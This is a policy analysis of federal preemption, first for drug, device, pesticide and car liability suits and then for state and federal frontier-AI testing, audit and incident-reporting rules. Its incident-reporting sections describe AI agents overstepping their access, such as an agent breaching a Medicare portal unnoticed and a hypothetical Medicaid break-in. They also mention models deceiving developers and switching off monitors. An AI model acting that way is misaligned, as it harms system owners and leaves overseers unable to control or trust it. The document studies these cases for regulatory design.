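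The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) that the companies could not obey both laws, because state law required a stronger label and federal law forbade them to write one without the FDA's help. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, noted that the companies had never asked for that help. She would have made them prove, as Wyeth had to, that the FDA would have refused.

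The federal label is therefore a floor for a brand-name company and a uniform standard for a generic one, even though the pills are equivalent. The majority conceded that, from the patients' point of view, the distinction "makes little sense". The exception covered most prescriptions, since generics made up 75% of them in 2009. Congress has never given patients a federal right to damages for an unsafe drug, so someone who loses a state claim to preemption usually has no other claim against the company.

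Suing the brand-name company instead is difficult. Justia's *Huck v. Wyeth, Inc* (2014) describes an Iowa patient who took only generic metoclopramide and sued both the generic and brand-name manufacturers. The trial court dismissed her claim against the generic company because of preemption, and her claim against the brand-name companies because they had not made the pills that injured her.

The safety problem is worse when the brand-name company stops selling the drug, because no manufacturer still selling it has to fear a lawsuit over a weak warning. Sotomayor cited studies that found the brand-name version was no longer sold for between a third and a half of generic drugs. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic companies strengthen their own labels, which would probably have restored the lawsuits, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

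Two years after *Mensing*, the Supreme Court blocked another kind of lawsuit over generic drugs. Karen Bartlett took generic sulindac, a painkiller, and developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that destroys the skin. It left her severely disfigured and nearly blind. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2013), the label listed the disease as a possible side effect but did not specifically warn about it. She sued over the drug's design instead of its label, and a New Hampshire jury awarded her $21 million.

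The manufacturer could change neither the drug's chemistry nor its label. A federal appeals court said it could have stopped selling sulindac in New Hampshire, or kept selling it and compensated the few people it harmed. SCOTUSblog's *Details* recounts that the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning by five votes to four in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013). The companies in *Mensing* could also have left the market, and the Court had still found a conflict between state and federal law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett*, its page on the case, that the appeals court's approach would have created a "balkanized market" in which some states had a drug and others did not.

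The Chamber's worry is reasonable for a drug that many patients need, but it is a weaker reply to the suggestion that the company pay damages, since the company could raise the price to cover rare injuries. After Bartlett fell ill, the FDA recommended that every drug in sulindac's class carry a specific warning about her disease. That warning could protect later patients, but Bartlett still lost her damages award.

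### A warning the FDA had turned down

Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax protects bones by slowing the breakdown of old bone cells. This may also keep tiny cracks from healing, so that a thigh bone eventually breaks. Merck scientists had raised this possibility by 1991, and the company told the FDA about it when seeking approval. Reports of such fractures then accumulated, and one doctor wrote that hospital staff had begun calling the injury the "Fosamax Fracture".

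In 2008 Merck asked to add these fractures to the label's list of side effects and include a longer warning about "stress fractures". The FDA accepted the first change and rejected the second. It said Merck's justification was inadequate and invited the company to apply again, but Merck withdrew the application. In 2011 the FDA ordered a warning about "atypical" thigh fractures. Merck again proposed the term "stress fracture", and the agency again refused, this time explaining that most doctors understand the term to mean a minor injury.

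More than 500 patients who broke their thighs between 1999 and 2010 sued Merck. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court used their case to define the "clear evidence" that a brand-name company needs. The company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve one. A judge decides whether the company has shown this, because judges are better than juries at interpreting an agency's decisions.

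The case went back to the appeals court, which ruled against Merck again. *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*, a note from the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that the judges ruled against preemption because they could not tell whether the FDA had doubted the link between Fosamax and the injury or had only objected to the injury's name. On June 16, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, which allowed 1,046 Fosamax cases to continue, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025).

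The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market group that had urged the justices to take the case, objects that Congress never meant "twelve laypeople" to rewrite a drug label in hindsight. The objection has some force, because Merck gave the FDA the data and proposed a warning, the FDA rejected it, and Merck may still have to pay. But the FDA had invited Merck to try again, and the explanation it gave in 2011 suggests that the wording was at least part of the problem. If any rejection were enough to protect a company from lawsuits, a company could propose a badly worded warning in order to have it rejected. A court would have reason to discourage this even if Merck did not do it on purpose.

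The *Albrecht* test also gives companies a reason to be candid, since it protects them only if they have told the regulator everything relevant. Lawsuits can't easily create that incentive directly, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that federal law bars state claims that rest only on deceiving the FDA. The *Mensing* rule gives generic companies no such incentive, because it protects them whether or not they told the agency about their concerns.

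### Medical devices, pesticides and cars

Federal approval blocks more state lawsuits where Congress has written an express preemption clause, as it has for medical devices. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after its balloon catheter burst while his doctor was widening a blocked artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on its label, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against him. The device statute bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the FDA had put the catheter through premarket approval, a detailed review that took the agency about 1,200 hours on average. Most devices instead go through a review averaging about 20 hours, which checks that they are equivalent to something already on sale. In 1996 the Court had allowed a lawsuit over a device that reached the market that way.

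Among medical devices, a firm gets more protection if the FDA has reviewed its product more closely. This pattern does not hold across product types. The FDA also reviews new brand-name drugs very thoroughly, but their makers can still lose in court because Congress never extended the device clause to drugs.

The Court relied on *Riegel* this June in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, the weedkiller case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that if approval of a medical device preempts extra state requirements, "so too must EPA's registration of pesticides" (quoted in FindLaw). The EPA's decision that Roundup needed no cancer warning was itself a federal labeling requirement, as Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. Unlike Merck, Monsanto did not have to show that it had proposed a warning and been refused.

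The Supreme Court's formal judgment, *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026), reversed the lower court's decision and returned the case to the Missouri appeals court in July. Monsanto's owner, Bayer, also faces thousands of other claims that Roundup caused cancer, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). Those that depend on a missing cancer warning are now much less likely to succeed. Before the ruling, two federal appeals courts had allowed such claims and one had blocked them.

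Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) reads it as covering health warnings that the EPA has assessed and found unnecessary. On that reading, a suit over a danger the agency never examined might survive. Patients and farmworkers can still bring parallel claims, in which, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, breaking the state rule would also break the federal one. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods. For the drugs and cosmetics, that overlooks the fact that Congress expressly preserved product liability suits when it preempted state rules on them in 1997.

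A savings clause doesn't settle the question either. The same clause was in force when the Court blocked the airbag suit in *Geier* and when it allowed the seatbelt suit in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on crash wearing only a lap belt, while two relatives with shoulder belts survived. Regulators had allowed lap belts in that seat mainly because shoulder belts there seemed too expensive for the benefit, whereas in *Geier* they had wanted a mix of devices. The Court reasoned that regulators weigh costs whenever they set a standard, so if that alone blocked lawsuits, every federal minimum would become a maximum.

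| Case | Product | Can the injured person sue? | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wyeth* | Brand-name drug | Yes | The company could add a warning before the FDA approved it |
| *Albrecht* | Brand-name drug, after the FDA turned down a warning | Yes, unless the FDA knew the full case for the warning and refused it | An unclear refusal does not prove a conflict |
| *Mensing* | Generic drug with a weak label | No | The label must match the brand-name one |
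| *Bartlett* | Generic drug with a dangerous design | No | The company could change neither the drug nor the label |
| *Riegel* | Device with premarket approval | Only on a parallel claim | Express clause |
| *Durnell* | Pesticide | Not over a warning the EPA judged unnecessary | Express clause |
| *Geier* | Car without a driver's airbag | No | Regulators wanted a mix of devices |
| *Williamson* | Car with a lap belt | Yes | Regulators had no important reason to preserve the choice |

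Bloomberg Law's *PLIVA Inc. v. Mensing* describes a "tradition of inconsistency" in the Court's rulings on medical products. Much of that inconsistency comes from the statutes, so the description is a little harsh on the justices. A legislator who votes for federal safety duties without specifying whether compliance is a defense should expect courts to take years to settle the question, possibly with results nobody in Congress intended.

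### What a regulator sees and what a jury sees

The best argument for deferring to an expert agency is that warnings can do harm. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Albrecht*, the FDA arranges labels to "prevent overwarning", because speculative risks can distract doctors from serious ones or discourage them from using a good drug. Suppose a warning leads some patients to stop taking a drug. Let *r* be their chance of suffering the side effect and *H* the harm it does. Let *b* be the chance that the drug would have saved them from an illness, and *B* the harm that illness does. The warning helps these patients on balance only if

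*rH* > *bB*.

If the side effect harms 1 patient in 1,000, the drug prevents an illness in 1 in 100, and the two are equally bad, a warning that makes 10,000 people stop taking the drug prevents 10 injuries but leaves 100 people with an illness they would have avoided. A jury hears from one of the 10 people a warning would have spared, but the 100 never come to court, and most of them won't know that a warning contributed to their illness. In *Wyeth*, Breyer raised a similar concern about cost, noting an argument that liability can raise prices until sick people can't get the drugs they need.

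The argument fits some of these cases much better than others. A drip would have given Levine the same drug safely, so a warning against IV push had almost no *bB* to weigh against it. Metoclopramide's risk to long-term patients was so high that a clear time limit on treatment was an easy decision. Sulindac is the best case for deference, because nobody could make it safer and a verdict that drove it off the market would have taken it from everyone it helped.

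Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has proposed that courts get the regulator's evidence on the particular risk and base their decision on what the agency examined. This would have helped Wyeth very little, since the trial judge found that neither the company nor the FDA had given more than passing attention to IV push. The proposal avoids the main weakness of the 2006 preamble, which claimed the same protection for every approved label, however little the FDA had considered a danger.

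Defenders of lawsuits reply that regulators can't examine what they don't know about. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Wyeth*, writing that lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and encourage companies to disclose them. The FDA then had some 11,000 drugs to monitor, and outside reviews had repeatedly found it short of staff and money. Until 2007, the agency could not order a company to change a label.

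But the Phenergan and Fosamax cases support the reply less than they first appear to, because the FDA already knew something about both risks. Wyeth had reported the first amputation to it in 1967, and Merck had told it about the possible effect on bones before Fosamax went on sale. Manufacturers of both brand-name and generic drugs must also report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, whether or not anyone sues. Levine's trial mostly added attention, as her lawyers gathered the scattered amputations into one argument and made someone answer it. That is valuable when an agency oversees thousands of products and a report can sit in a file for years. It would matter less for a well-staffed regulator that watched only a handful of companies, as a frontier AI regulator would.

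### Measuring what lawsuits add

The threat of lawsuits did not produce quick warnings in these cases either. Patients could sue brand-name companies throughout, yet Phenergan's label still had no specific warning about IV push after more than 30 years of amputations. Metoclopramide's label mentioned tardive dyskinesia in 1985 but had no 12-week limit on treatment until 2004, and the FDA's strongest warning came in 2009. These histories can't show how often lawsuits work, though, because a company that warns promptly gives patients little to sue over, so its drug is less likely to end up in a Supreme Court opinion. The figures Sotomayor cited on generics measure how many people lost the right to sue, not how many were injured as a result.

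*Mensing* offers a way to measure the effect on warnings. Before June 2011, generic companies had reason to fear lawsuits, since two federal appeals courts had allowed them. Afterward they had much less. Where a brand-name company still sold the drug, someone with power over the label could still face a suit, but where it had left the market nobody could. Let *T* be the average time between the first clear signal of a danger in side-effect reports and a stronger warning. The effect of losing the lawsuits is then roughly

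(*T* after − *T* before, brand gone) − (*T* after − *T* before, brand still sold).

If *T* rose from 30 months to 40 in the first group and from 30 to 32 in the second, preemption would have delayed warnings by about eight months. Researchers would need to compare drugs of similar age and risk, because companies tend to abandon old drugs whose dangers are already well known. They would also need to count warnings that the FDA later withdrew and patients who gave up a useful drug, so that they don't treat every added warning as a gain.

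A similar study could test how *Riegel* affected recalls and injuries by comparing devices that had premarket approval with devices that got only the lighter check, before and after 2008. Roundup is harder to study because a company that prints one label for the whole country responds to the strictest court. Comparing states where courts had blocked the lawsuits with states where courts had allowed them would therefore reveal little about warnings.

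If warnings come just as quickly without lawsuits, the FDA's expertise would be a good reason to let approval settle what a label must contain. Congress would still have to decide who pays for injuries like Bartlett's. It could compensate injured patients without letting juries rewrite labels, for instance through a fund like the one it set up for vaccine injuries in 1986.

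## Testing and audits of frontier models under each kind of clause

No American law makes a developer pass a test before releasing a frontier model that is comparable to the FDA's review of a manufacturer's clinical trials before a new drug goes on sale. State laws mostly require developers to publish what they do, and the federal government relies on voluntary testing. A federal bar on state rules would therefore affect tests that states might require later more than anything they require now.

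### What the three state laws require

All three states require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework covers the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, how the developer checks a model against them, and how it reduces the risk. The developer decides most of the content. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires a description of how the developer "approaches" these subjects. New York's version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is a little firmer because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. None of the laws names a particular test or sets a passing score.

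A test is required only if a developer writes it into its own framework. If a company promises to measure whether each model could help someone make a biological weapon, skipping that measurement breaks the law. But the company can change the promise, and under the Illinois General Assembly's act it then has 30 days to publish the new version of its framework and a justification.

Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. This requirement makes them disclose tests but not run them, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

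| Duty on large developers | California | New York | Illinois | Does it require a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | Only tests the developer has promised in the framework |
| Summary of risk assessments with each new model | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | No, only disclosure of tests already done |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | January 1, 2028 | No, only a check on compliance |

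The California date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the New York date from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois audit date from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and state officials are entitled only to the redacted report.

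An auditor might well find that a developer skipped a promised test, and the attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. But the auditor doesn't have to test the model and can't delay its release.

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside checks too. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required them and met fierce opposition, while California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Some New York legislators want to try again. One State Senate bill would require a yearly check by an outside verifier. Another, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in May, would have the state's financial regulator set minimum standards for the frameworks.

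### What the federal government has arranged so far

Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to design a program through which developers can submit their most capable models. The government may examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not cover biological weapons, and it prohibits using the program as a basis for mandatory licensing.

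Ten days later, the government banned foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Bullock writes that the ban in practice forced the company to withdraw one of them, Fable 5, from the public altogether. So the government can act forcefully against a model it considers dangerous, but it had no settled procedure for testing the model first or hearing the company's side.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

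The companies agreed on deadlines at a December 3 meeting with officials, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, each is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a process for its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

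If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. That is progress, but a company that missed a deadline would break a promise to the White House, not a law. The controls also mainly aim to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a different problem from preventing a model from helping a user grow a pathogen.

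### Licensed auditors in the House bills

The House bills would require some outside review. Under the June draft, every large developer would have had to hire an IVO, a federally licensed auditor, within a year and undergo a review every six months, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The IVO would have checked whether the developer followed the rules and whether its safeguards were good enough. Bullock noted that the government could have fined a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

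The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act keeps the review of safeguards only for the very largest developers. Its yearly compliance audit for large developers closely copies the one in Illinois, except that the federal auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own framework rather than with the requirements of the law.

The IVO has a harder question to answer. It must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk. Let *B* be the value of those benefits, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do. The developer meets the standard if

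*B* > *pH*.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If a model's expected benefits must exceed its expected harm, a model with expected benefits of $20 billion is acceptable when the chance of catastrophe is below 2%, and one with benefits of $100 billion is acceptable when it is below 10%. Weighing benefits against risks is sensible in principle, and the FDA does it with drugs, but nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe for a new model with much confidence. Unlike a test with a fixed passing score, this formula also permits more danger as a model becomes more valuable.

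If the IVO finds the safeguards inadequate, it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will make the recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. The developer must also publish a redacted report.

The bill does not directly order the developer to make the corrections, so Bullock's complaint about the June draft still partly applies. The Under Secretary must write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action", which could add that requirement. The bill is much tougher when an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model. The first suspension order lasts up to 45 days, and later ones last 90 days and can be renewed. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day.

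### A state test for help with biological weapons

Suppose that, after Congress has acted, a state bars developers from releasing a frontier model until an independent laboratory has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons. If the model gives a novice substantial help, the developer must fix it before release.

| Federal clause | May the state enforce the test? | Binding test duty that remains |
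|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, as the House passed it in 2025 | Not for ten years, unless a breach is a crime | None |
| June 2026 draft | Not for three years | No specific test, but an IVO reviews every large developer's safeguards twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act | No, except for models its own agencies buy | Tests in the developer's framework, plus any that federal rules add; an IVO reviews the largest developers' safeguards |
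| Floor | Yes | The state's test, plus any federal one |

The moratorium would leave the fewest testing and audit requirements in place. It would suspend SB 53 as well, so a developer that had promised in its framework to test for biological risks could drop the test without breaking that law. Federal scientists could still examine models under their voluntary agreements with developers, but they could not require developers to allow it.

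The June draft would block the state's law because it bars states from regulating "development", which includes testing before release. Under the reasoning of the slaughterhouse case, a legislature probably couldn't avoid this by requiring the test the day after release. A test after release would also be a poor safeguard for a model whose weights the developer publishes, because nobody can recall the copies.

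The FRONTIER Act is more explicit. It bars any requirement that a developer obtain outside certification as a condition of release, or give outsiders access to model weights for an evaluation. The uncertainty over the word "new" doesn't affect a testing law passed after the federal act, which would be new in both senses. A state that passed its law first could argue that its testing requirement still applies, so states that want one have a reason to pass it before the federal act.

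The state could order developers to run the test themselves, and it could also refuse to buy any model that had not passed an outside test. Of the two New York proposals, the yearly outside check clearly falls under the bar, but the minimum standards for frameworks might survive, since the bar covers what developers disclose and not how good their safeguards must be.

The Under Secretary must set federal minimum requirements for safety frameworks and could include the same outside test for biological risks. Every large developer would then have to arrange the test, which would be better than a single state's rule because the federal government has the weapons scientists. But if the Under Secretary left the test out, no state could require it. An IVO would have to consider biological weapons, which the bill counts as a catastrophic risk, but it might accept the developer's own results.

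Under a floor, the state's test would remain in force, provided Congress had ruled out implied preemption, and in practice it would protect people in every state. The state would need to find a laboratory that could run the test safely, and other states might choose different laboratories and passing scores. A careful legislature would let a developer satisfy the state rule by passing an equivalent federal test.

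### Whether a second audit is worth having

The case against duplicate audits is stronger for AI than for most industries. An auditor may need to see a developer's unreleased models, its security arrangements and the questions it uses to test for biological weapons. Each additional audit team adds people who know how the safeguards work and where they fail. Audits also take time from the safety staff, who are best placed to fix whatever the auditors find.

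Illinois has already addressed much of the problem of duplicate state and federal audits. It extends California's rule on equivalent federal incident reports to audits, so a developer can comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law that state officials have designated as at least substantially equivalent. The state audit would be an extra burden mainly when Illinois judged the federal one weaker, which is also when a second check is most useful. Developers might still object that state officials, not federal ones, decide what is equivalent.

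How much a second audit adds depends on whether the two auditors make the same mistakes. Let *m* be the chance that one auditor misses a serious flaw, and let *ρ* measure how closely the two auditors' errors are correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both miss it is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each of two audits misses 30% of serious flaws and their errors are independent, both miss only 9%. If their errors have a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.5, both miss about 20%. If the developer hires the same firm for both audits, the figure could stay at 30%, because the second audit might catch no serious flaws that the first missed.

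Bullock worries that auditors paid by developers will compete to be lenient. He thinks only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage a developer from hiring an auditor that approves without scrutiny. A second auditor paid by the same developer would be under the same pressure, which suggests that *ρ* would be high.

Federal licensing would help, because an IVO would lose its license if a developer it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. The IVO would therefore have a good reason to report problems, although the developer would still choose the IVO and the bill would shield it from most lawsuits. The yearly compliance auditors would not need a license, so for developers below the top tier, the federal system would have the weakness that Bullock sees in Illinois. The White House Accord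 would have the same weakness if its signers can choose their own auditors.

A second compliance audit of the same framework, by another firm the developer chooses, would probably add little. An outside test for a danger that no federal rule covers could be very valuable, even if it meant giving another laboratory access to the model. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring either the audit or the test. Matched displacement would avoid most of the duplication and still let states require tests for dangers that federal rules don't cover. Congress could also strengthen the federal audit by having the regulator choose the auditor instead of the developer.

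## Incident reporting under each kind of clause

An incident report should reach a government within days of something going wrong, whereas outside auditors examine a developer's work once or twice a year. The three state frontier laws and both House bills of 2026 require incident reports. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the June draft with the state laws, and on section 4 of the FRONTIER Act.

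| Text | Who must report | To whom | Usual deadline | Does a theft of weights or loss of control count if nobody is hurt? | Does deceiving the developer count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Every frontier developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | Yes |
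| Illinois's SB 315 | Every frontier developer | State authorities | 72 hours | No | Yes |
| June 2026 draft | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue | Commerce Department's AI center | 15 days | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Every frontier developer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | Yes | Yes |

All five shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

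The reporting deadlines also start running at different times. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once a developer has learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The FRONTIER Act uses New York's trigger, which makes it harder for a company to delay its report by prolonging its investigation. Early reports will contain mistakes, but the bill lets developers amend them.

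The bill's rule on imminent danger appears to contain a drafting error. The 24-hour report goes to a law enforcement agency, and the duty to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent danger. A developer could argue that once it has reported to law enforcement, it doesn't have to tell the Under Secretary. The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted their new office to miss the most urgent incidents, and one added sentence would fix the error.

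### What has to go wrong

Under SB 53, a developer whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft unless it leads to death or injury. This threshold is odd because a thief can keep the weights for years, and if someone is eventually hurt in another country, the developer may never learn that its model was involved. A loss of control likewise has to be reported only if it kills or injures someone. The June draft dropped the requirement of actual harm.

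But the June draft left out deception, which the state laws include. They cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act restores deception to the definition and keeps the June draft's broader treatment of theft and loss of control. For frontier developers, its definition is therefore wider than any of the state ones, and its deadline is as short as New York's. In the earlier model, *f* is at least as high as *s* here, so replacing the state duties would not weaken incident reporting and would strengthen it in California.

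The bill's weakness is that it leaves so much to the developer's judgment. It doesn't define "loss of control", and a company that finds its model switching off a monitor might sincerely conclude that catastrophic risk has not materially increased.

### The Medicare breach, moved to an American state

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

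Suppose a frontier developer's agent had instead broken into an American state's portal for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, but nobody was hurt and no one stole any weights. The three state laws would probably not have required a report. Even if the breach was a loss of control, it caused no injury, and breaking into someone else's computer is not the same as deceiving the developer. A report would be due only if the agent had also hidden its actions from the developer in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

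Under the two House bills, the answer depends on whether the breach was a "loss of control". A state official would say that an agent breaking into a government system without permission is plainly out of control. The developer could reply that it was able to switch the agent off at any time and simply hadn't noticed what it was doing. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer's argument some support, because its definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks separately from evading human control, which suggests that a model can do one without the other. The official's reading seems more natural, but the developer's lawyers could defend the narrower one.

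To run the clocks, suppose the breach happened on June 15. The dates below assume that the definition covers it.

| Text | Is a report required? | Due date if the developer knew on June 15 | Due date if it first noticed on September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, without deception | June 30 | September 16 |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not, without deception | June 18 | September 4 |
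| June 2026 draft | If it was a loss of control | June 30 | September 16 |
| FRONTIER Act | If it was a loss of control, or involved deception that showed higher catastrophic risk | June 18 | September 4 |

The 24-hour rule would not apply, because the breach put nobody in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The last column is troubling because every reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. A company that monitors its agents poorly could tell the government in September and still be on time. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would not fix this. Legislators would have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do and review those records.

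None of the five texts requires the developer to tell the owner of the portal, either. California's emergency office can pass a report on to other agencies, but it doesn't have to. Ordinary data breach laws mostly require the organization that holds the data to notify people, but in this case that organization might be the last to find out. A state could fill this gap by requiring anyone whose software enters a computer system without permission to tell the system's owner promptly. Such a rule would have helped Australia more than a report to a regulator, and both House bills would probably leave it in place because it would not single out AI developers.

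A state's options after learning of such a case would depend on the kind of federal clause. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked a new reporting duty unless violating it was a crime. The June draft would probably have let states keep and widen their reporting duties for released models, alongside the federal one. Under the FRONTIER Act, if "new" refers to time, California could keep its present definition, which misses the breach, but could not amend it to cover the next one. Under a federal floor that also ruled out implied preemption, California could amend its definition at once.

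### What nobody could require developers to report

The FRONTIER Act's bar on state reporting rules is much wider than its federal duty. The duty covers critical safety incidents involving frontier models. Section 9(a)(3) covers reports to any government of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", by anyone who builds, trains or owns one. Read literally, it would stop states from requiring developers to report any of the following, and the bill would not require it either:

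- the theft of a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, or of a specialized model of any size, such as one that designs proteins;
- the failure of a frontier model's safeguards, if someone discovers it before it leads to a critical safety incident;
- a criminal's use of a frontier model in a cyberattack that seriously hurts 20 people or does $500 million in damage;
- a chatbot's role in the suicide of an adult user;
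- a frontier model's attempt to deceive its developer during a test designed to provoke deception.

The second item is the hardest to explain, because the bar lists "material failure of a safety mitigation" and the federal definition doesn't. The Under Secretary could not fill these gaps by regulation, because the bill lets that official ask for more information about a critical safety incident but not add new kinds of incident. Other federal reporting rules would still apply in particular industries, such as the FDA's rules for medical devices.

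A court might well read the bar more narrowly. Its heading is "Frontier AI Incident Reporting", and its second half covers "other events" that bear on catastrophic harm, which suggests that the first half is about catastrophic harm too. The bill also preserves state rules on companies that deploy AI, so a state could argue that a company running a chatbot has to report as a deployer even if it also built the model. That argument fits the suicide example but helps little with weights stolen from a company's training cluster. A statement carried by Capitol Releases describes the bar as covering only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses. If the sponsors intend that, they could limit section 9(a)(3) to critical safety incidents, a term the bill already defines.

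The extra breadth wouldn't remove any reporting duty in the three state frontier laws, because those laws don't cover smaller models. But states would lose the chance to write one for them later, for instance after an accident with a small biological model.

Incident reporting could have two further gaps, even for frontier models. The 72-hour duty is "subject to" the creation of a federal reporting channel, so it could start months after the bar on the states. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, also points out that nothing ties the bar to the federal duties, so the bar could survive if a court struck them down. The essay's main concern is the transparency sections, and confidential incident reports are probably safer from a First Amendment challenge than documents a company has to publish. Still, the sponsors would lose nothing by adding a sentence that makes the bar depend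 on the duty.

### One report or several

In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". His argument is reasonable for incident reports, because a developer could fill in one form instead of several while its engineers are still containing the problem. Federal officials are also better placed than a state emergency office to tell whether a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights.

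Security is another reason to limit the number of recipients. A report may describe exactly how someone got past a developer's defenses. If each office that holds it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak with *n* offices is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

That is 1% for one office, about 3% for three and 39% for fifty. The real figures are unknown, but it is fairly clear that they rise with the number of offices.

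Sending all reports to a single recipient would also produce comparable statistics. California's emergency office must give the legislature its first yearly report on critical safety incidents on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly federal report from 2028. Because the definitions differ, California could count no incidents in a year when the federal office counted five thefts of model weights. Every frontier developer has to report to each of the three states under that state's law, so the problem with state reporting is more duplication than scattered evidence.

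Secrecy also has drawbacks. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials who need to know. Oddly, it expressly exempts IVO reports from federal freedom of information requests but not incident reports, which would have to rely on the general exemptions.

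States reply that they need notice because they have to deal with the consequences. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" when he criticized the June draft. His point is stronger in practical terms, since a state agency would have to take the Medicaid portal offline, and state officials would have to warn hospitals or a power company that an agent was attacking them. A yearly summary from Washington would not help them do either.

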